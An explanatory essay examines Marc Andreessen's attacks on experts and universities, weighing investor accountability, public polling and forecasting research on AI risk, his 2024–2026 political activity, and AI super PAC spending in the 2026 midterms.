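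Wright cited the June essay, in which Andreessen dismissed the "outsourcing panic" of the 2000s because by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. People had worried that jobs would move from America to countries like China, and a global total would look healthy even if that happened. Economists have found that outsourcing and automation did hurt many American workers. Andreessen was relying on the kind of abstract theory he objects to when he used a global total to tell people that a loss in their own town hadn't happened.

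The reply that Andreessen is unaccountable too doesn't refute his criticism of experts, who could still be as unaccountable as he says. It works better against his remedy, because if being unelected and insulated disqualifies people from shaping everyone's future, it disqualifies venture capitalists as well as professors. This objection has gained force as his political influence has grown. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, went further and described the manifesto as a political project to shield investors and entrepreneurs "from democratic accountability".

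Andreessen's defenders can reasonably answer that a regulator can forbid things and an investor can't, and that nobody has to buy what a start-up sells. But people also live with technologies they never bought. Wiblin made a similar point to Silver when he observed that people in Nigeria who dislike the risks OpenAI takes can do almost nothing about them.

Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, seems to be one of the people the sentence is about. In his reply, *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, he was uneasy about the mockery the manifesto had attracted, because "an awful lot of what Andreessen says is true, albeit not new". He noted that Andreessen's paragraph on American strength could have come from a century of essays in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought that much of what thinkers like Andreessen get right was already established scholarship, which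 would mean that the manifesto owes a good deal to the ivory tower.

Neil Chilson then argued in City Journal that the hostile reviews showed how pessimistic America's intelligentsia had become, and that the manifesto "triggers all the right people". Experts' annoyance is weak evidence for the manifesto, since bad arguments annoy them too. In his second reply, Drezner described himself as a fan of globalization and innovation and granted that excessive regulation can stifle new ideas. But he asked what happens if the reason for government intervention is "the incompetence and malfeasance" of Silicon Valley's own entrepreneurs. His main example was cryptocurrency, a lightly regulated market that Andreessen and others had promoted and that produced many frauds.

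### Do investors pay for their mistakes?

Drezner's example bears on the best reply available to Andreessen. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that a seller who gets things wrong "either learns and changes" or leaves the market. On this view, an investor is accountable in a way that a tenured professor is not, because the investor loses money by judging badly.

Silver told Wiblin that the top venture firms run very little risk of ruin. They spread each fund over many companies, and the best founders come to them first because of their past success, which Andreessen described to Silver as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Silver calculated from figures Andreessen gave him that almost every fund would make some money. Founders carry much more of the risk, since each may spend ten years on one idea that fails. Venture firms also invest mostly other people's money, including that of pension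 funds and university endowments, and charge an annual fee whether or not the investments do well.

Venture investors do lose money, and a firm with enough bad funds will struggle to raise another, so they face more discipline than most commentators. But that discipline comes only from investors' own losses, not from the losses of other people. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the venture firm Sequoia Capital wrote off an investment of more than $200 million. FTX's customers, who had never agreed to make a venture investment, were missing about $8 billion. The bankruptcy later recovered enough to repay most of them, but only after a long wait, and the repayments were based on what their holdings were worth in November 2022, when prices were low.

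AI could widen this gap. Investors can lose only the money they invested, however much damage the company does to other people, so they may be attracted to a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Markets correct this only when a court or a regulator makes the company pay for the damage, and no court could do so after the kind of catastrophe that AI-risk researchers fear. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who calls for a long pause, because patients bear the harm if the pause delays a cure.

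### Is fear of AI a luxury belief?

Andreessen told Pethokoukis that ordinary people were "actually quite optimistic" about technology and that pessimism about it came from elites. He cited surveys showing high trust in technology companies. But in August 2023, two months before the manifesto, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% felt more excited than concerned.

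The gap has not closed. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought so in October, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

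These numbers are too large for the opinion to belong only to an elite. Fewer than four in ten American adults have a bachelor's degree. Even if every graduate were in Quinnipiac's 73%, more than 30 points of it would have to come from people without a degree. An opinion that common can't do much to set the upper class apart.

Andreessen could reply that elites spread the fear to the public, as his phrase "demoralization campaign" suggests. That may be partly true, but then the fear would be propaganda rather than a luxury belief. He could also repeat what he told Pethokoukis, that behavior is better evidence than polls and that people who complain about technology keep using it. But someone can use a chatbot every day and still want its makers to slow down.

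The other half of Henderson's definition concerns whom a belief harms, and the charge is stronger on this point. If AI brings cheap medicine and tutoring, delay will hurt poor people most, as Silver argued. But optimism about AI can also meet the definition. It brings status in Silicon Valley, and if AI destroys jobs faster than it creates them, the optimists there will not be the worst off. None of this shows whether the fear of AI is justified, since a fashionable or popular opinion can still be wrong.

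### How well do experts predict?

The best evidence for calling experts know-it-alls comes from a credentialed expert, the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question asked whether something would stay the same, increase, or decrease. As a group, the experts did little or no better than if they had given each answer equal odds, and simple statistical rules beat them. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders, and the experts the media consulted most tended to be the most overconfident.

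Tetlock did not conclude that expertise is worthless, since undergraduates who read a short briefing did much worse than the experts. He also found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. Andreessen's claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is a clear example of hedgehog thinking.

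In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who are unusually accurate year after year, many of them amateurs in the subjects they forecast. His work supports part of Andreessen's complaint, since a record of accurate predictions is a better reason to trust someone than a credential. But it also gives no reason to trust investors who haven't kept such a record.

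The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, applied these methods to the risk of human extinction in 2022. Its tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they debated for months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

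A critic of experts will naturally prefer the lower number. Wiblin pointed out to Silver that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Silver still sided with the AI experts, because he thought they knew about the usual forecasting biases and also had technical knowledge. He added that surveys that included engineers at AI companies also found considerable worry.

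In 2025 the institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%.

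The AI experts did not foresee everything, but they had not exaggerated what AI would soon be able to do, and the professional skeptics did worse. That doesn't make the 3% right, because fast progress doesn't imply danger, and accuracy on the short-term questions had little relation to how much long-term risk a forecaster saw. Andreessen also expected AI to become very powerful, but he disagrees with the worried experts about whether people will stay in control of it. He made his own forecast about that in the manifesto: "we are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology." He gave no probability or date, so nobody can score it.

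## Andreessen, universities and expertise from 2024 to 2026

When Andreessen called experts "unelected" in October 2023, he held no government post. By the end of 2026 he was an appointed science adviser to the president and had given $25 million to a network of political committees that wants light regulation of AI. He had also attacked two of the country's leading universities in private messages that leaked in 2025.

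### Into politics

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups, or "Little Tech", in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They published it in July 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump for president that month, citing the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust.

Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that Andreessen and Horowitz really wanted access to power. He quotes Horowitz complaining that the two had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but never Biden. Horowitz had also contacted an MIT office mate of Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to try to get a meeting. The meetings with Biden's officials show that a16z already had far more access to government than most professors do. Seeking such meetings doesn't prove Masnick's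 point, since most firms with money at stake in a rule want to meet the people who write it.

Tiku (2025) reported in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen says colleges will ‘pay the price’ for DEI* that after Trump won, Andreessen "quietly helped shape the administration's hiring and policy decisions". The White House said at the time that he was not an official adviser. In 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can recommend policies but can't make rules.

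### The messages of May 2025

In 2025 Andreessen belonged to a WhatsApp group in which Trump administration officials discussed AI policy with technology leaders and academics. People of Color in Tech's *Billionaire Tech Investor And Trump Adviser Says Colleges Will ‘Pay The Price’* (2025) says its members held varying political views. The group started in 2023 to connect investors with others interested in open AI development, which usually means publishing models for anyone to use. Tiku reported on the group in the Washington Post on 12 July 2025, after seeing screenshots and speaking to two anonymous members.

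On 3 May Andreessen told the group that he saw Stanford and MIT as "mainly political lobbying operations fighting American innovation". He and his wife had given Stanford millions of dollars. He wrote that universities were "at Ground Zero of the counterattack" from Trump voters, and that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, should get "the bureaucratic death penalty".

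*Leaked message show Marc Andreessen blasting elite colleges over DEI* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes his reasons at length. He objected to immigration and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, "two forms of discrimination" that he said had together cut off most children of Trump voters from higher education and corporate jobs. He wrote that the people responsible had "declared war on 70% of the country" and would suffer for it. He added that his own generation had been told to put up with discrimination because of earlier American bigotry, and that "my people are furious and not going to take it anymore".

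Andreessen didn't explain the 70%. Hetzner noted that readers had taken it to mean white Americans, who make up about 75% of the population. Taken literally, the claim about higher education is false, because most American colleges accept most applicants. It is more plausible for the most selective colleges. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful, so Andreessen was not alone in calling such policies discrimination. But the economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that year that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an elite college as middle-class children with similar test scores. One reason was that many of these colleges favored the children of alumni, which ending DEI programs would not change.

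The Department of Education had already opened investigations into 52 universities in March, and MIT had announced in May that it would close its DEI office. The White House said that officials had joined the group in a personal capacity and had not discussed official policy there. None of the published messages shows that Andreessen changed a government decision.

The messages repeat the manifesto's complaint that elite institutions have lost their original purpose and now look after themselves, but give different grounds for it. None of the published messages mentions AI-risk researchers or AI ethicists, even though the group was about AI policy. The complaint about immigration is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, which says that "a virtual United Nations of talent from all over the world" builds technology. Andreessen had invited his opponents to join him in 2023, but in 2025 he wanted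 them punished.

Andreessen connected universities with AI policy in another account of his politics, quoted in Liberal Currents' *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor*. He describes an unwritten "Deal" under which entrepreneurs got rich, gave their money away, supported fashionable causes and earned public admiration. He believes that elite universities broke it by turning students into "America-hating communists", and that the Biden administration broke it by trying to kill crypto and then AI. In this account, AI regulation and campus politics are both attacks on people like him. This helps explain his hostility to universities, but it is not an argument about whether AI is dangerous.

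### Who paid for Mosaic?

Critics of the messages replied that public research money had helped to make Andreessen rich. Hetzner traced his fortune to a large NSF grant in 1994, but the dates rule this out. Andreessen and Bina's browser, Mosaic, came out in 1993, and Andreessen graduated that December and moved to California. The research grant database Grantome lists a $3.73 million NSF award to the University of Illinois for Mosaic, with a budget that began in September 1994. According to the award's description, more than 300,000 copies were already in circulation. By that September, Andreessen had co-founded the company that became Netscape, which took that name after the university objected to its use of "Mosaic".

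The objection still holds despite the correction, because Andreessen and Bina wrote Mosaic at the university's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). The NSF established the center in 1985 after the astrophysicist Larry Smarr and seven colleagues sent it an unsolicited proposal, according to NCSA's *A Legacy of Innovation*. Andreessen worked there as a programmer for $6.85 an hour. In 2000 he told The Industry Standard, a technology magazine, that without the 1991 law that expanded federal funding for computing, the work "wouldn't have happened, at least, not until years later".

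Liberal Currents argues more broadly from this history that governments and universities do perhaps 80% of the work on a new technology, and companies take the risk of finishing it and selling it to the public. In its account, society lets a few investors get very rich in return, but expects them to accept regulation. The 80% figure is only illustrative, but it fits Netscape, which did not invent the internet, the web or HTML.

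Andreessen called for the NSF to be abolished rather than reformed, and Mosaic is a good example of what could be lost. The NSF paid for a center because scientists were short of supercomputers, and two programmers there wrote Mosaic, a browser for the general public. The federal government funded the work, though the idea came from people on the spot, as Hayek might have expected. Andreessen can still criticize the NSF today, since an agency can do good work in the 1980s and bad work 40 years later.

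*Marc Andreessen and the Billionaire Victims Club* (Last, 2025) adds that Andreessen got a cheap education. In 1989 a student from outside Illinois paid $9,312 a year for tuition, room and board at the university, or about $24,000 in 2025 money. Such a student would now pay $42,310. Last meant this as a point against Andreessen, but the price also gives families like the one he grew up in a good reason to be angry with universities. Andreessen did not mention the price in the published messages.

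### Money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would start with $100 million, support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The network wants a single set of federal AI rules that would override stricter state laws.

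Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million that month and another $12.5 million in February 2026, for a combined $50 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's filings, counts $80.8 million raised, so the two men supplied about 60% of it. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists their $50 million as personal donations, not the firm's money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported more than $140 million, but that was the network's own figure and included affiliated groups. One affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

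The largest fight was in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore beat an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

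The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) had found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

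The spending on safe seats has another possible explanation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the crypto industry's super PACs spread small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards loyal politicians and makes the committees look powerful. Leading the Future copied the crypto model and shares a strategist with the main crypto network, so it may have been doing the same. Donors who back a sure winner can't take much credit for the result, but the politician may be more willing to listen to them afterwards.

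Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the donors as a single group, "Big AI", which had given more than $180 million by September. This hides a disagreement, since Leading the Future and Public First want different laws. But the paper's concern that a few rich people have so much say over AI policy applies to both.

The midterms were also a small test of Andreessen's claim that markets and elections discipline people while credentials protect them. Voters rejected the network's most expensive general-election candidate. Yet Forbes put Andreessen's fortune at about $18.5 billion that month, so his $25 million was roughly 0.14% of it. For a household with $200,000, the same share would be a $270 donation.

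### Spiers on anti-intellectualism from above

In *The Anti-Intellectualism of Silicon Valley Elites*, a 2026 column for The Nation, the journalist Elizabeth Spiers gives a different account of what Andreessen and other technology billionaires have against experts. She starts from the historian Richard Hofstadter's 1963 book *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life*, which she reads as describing a resentment that usually came from people outside the educated elite. She argues that it now comes from inside that elite, from wealthy and often well-educated men who think they have nothing left to learn.

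Spiers traces this attitude to the American myth of the self-made man. She argues that someone who credits his success to his own genius has no reason to value or fund universities, and may come to think that knowledge is only worth having if it makes money. Her examples include Peter Thiel's program that pays young people to skip college and Andreessen's boast that he avoids introspection.

Her best point is that the industry's wealth rests partly on research that universities carried out and governments funded. Mosaic is a clear example. Hofstadter's distinction between intelligence, which solves practical problems, and intellect, which questions and criticizes, would also support her argument. In his manifesto, Andreessen praises "radical competence" and shows little patience with people whose job is to criticize.

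But Spiers claims much more than her examples support. From a few remarks by a few famous men, she concludes that technology leaders "do not want to think" and that Silicon Valley is among the parts of American life least welcoming to rigorous thought. AI companies employ many scientists with doctorates, including some of the AI-risk researchers Andreessen dislikes. Someone can also avoid introspection and still care about ideas. Andreessen recommends 56 thinkers at the end of an essay, presumably because he wants people to read some of them. Spiers says that billionaires fear educated workers might organize against them, but her main evidence is Hofstadter's story about a business school that refused to teach a course on trade unions decades before Silicon Valley existed.

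### AI as everyone's expert

In 2026 Andreessen presented AI as a way to spread expertise. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI gives individuals abilities that once required teams of experts, according to a16z's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). He also said on the program that AI had already reached artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability across most mental work. The headline of Hale (2026), *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, comes from that remark.

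A month later, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argued that AI could greatly widen access to expertise in medicine, education and law, and that many of the largest obstacles were institutional. His interviewer worked for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the June essay, he had accused think tanks, among other institutions, of paying people to attack AI.

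These interviews are hard to reconcile with contempt for expert knowledge. A chatbot can give a patient good medical advice largely because it learned from what doctors and scientists wrote. Chatbots may depend less on these experts as AI makes more discoveries, but promising everyone an expert still makes sense only if expertise is worth having.

Andreessen more likely objects to the power of institutions to decide who counts as an expert and what other people may do without an expert. Institutions can use that power to serve themselves at the public's expense, as when a profession limits its numbers to keep fees high. But a license helps a patient who can't tell a good doctor from a confident fraud. An AI adviser creates the same difficulty because the people who most need its advice are often the least able to spot its mistakes, so somebody has to test it and users have to decide whether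 to trust the tester.

The a16z partner Anish Acharya made a similar case for AI in a September interview, saying that it lets people without specialist skills write software or make music. According to 李's *a16z合伙人深度访谈*, a Chinese report on the interview, Acharya also disputed the prediction, which worries many AI-risk researchers, that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. He said that laboratories were using AI to speed up their research, but that the data did not support endless acceleration. His argument was about evidence, unlike Andreessen's remarks about cults and paid doomers. Neither Andreessen nor a16z seems to have made a widely reported reply to the proposals for pacing AI development that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November.

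Also in September, a16z announced its own school. *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (Torenberg, 2026) describes a full-time, in-person program in San Francisco for people leaving high school. Students will take courses, pursue their own projects and possibly work at partner companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI. The teachers will include company founders, investors and "people who write textbooks". Torenberg praises college as a place to meet future collaborators. Torenberg also cites popular classes at the Stanford and Harvard business schools as models for the curriculum, although Andreessen had called Stanford a lobbying operation sixteen months earlier.

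A school that promises to select "the best young people in the world" will probably become a credential, even if it grants no degrees. So Andreessen's firm doesn't object to certifying talent when it trusts the people doing it. That makes AI-risk researchers an odd target, because nobody needs a license to study the dangers of AI, and these researchers can't stop anyone from building it unless they persuade a company or a government to act.
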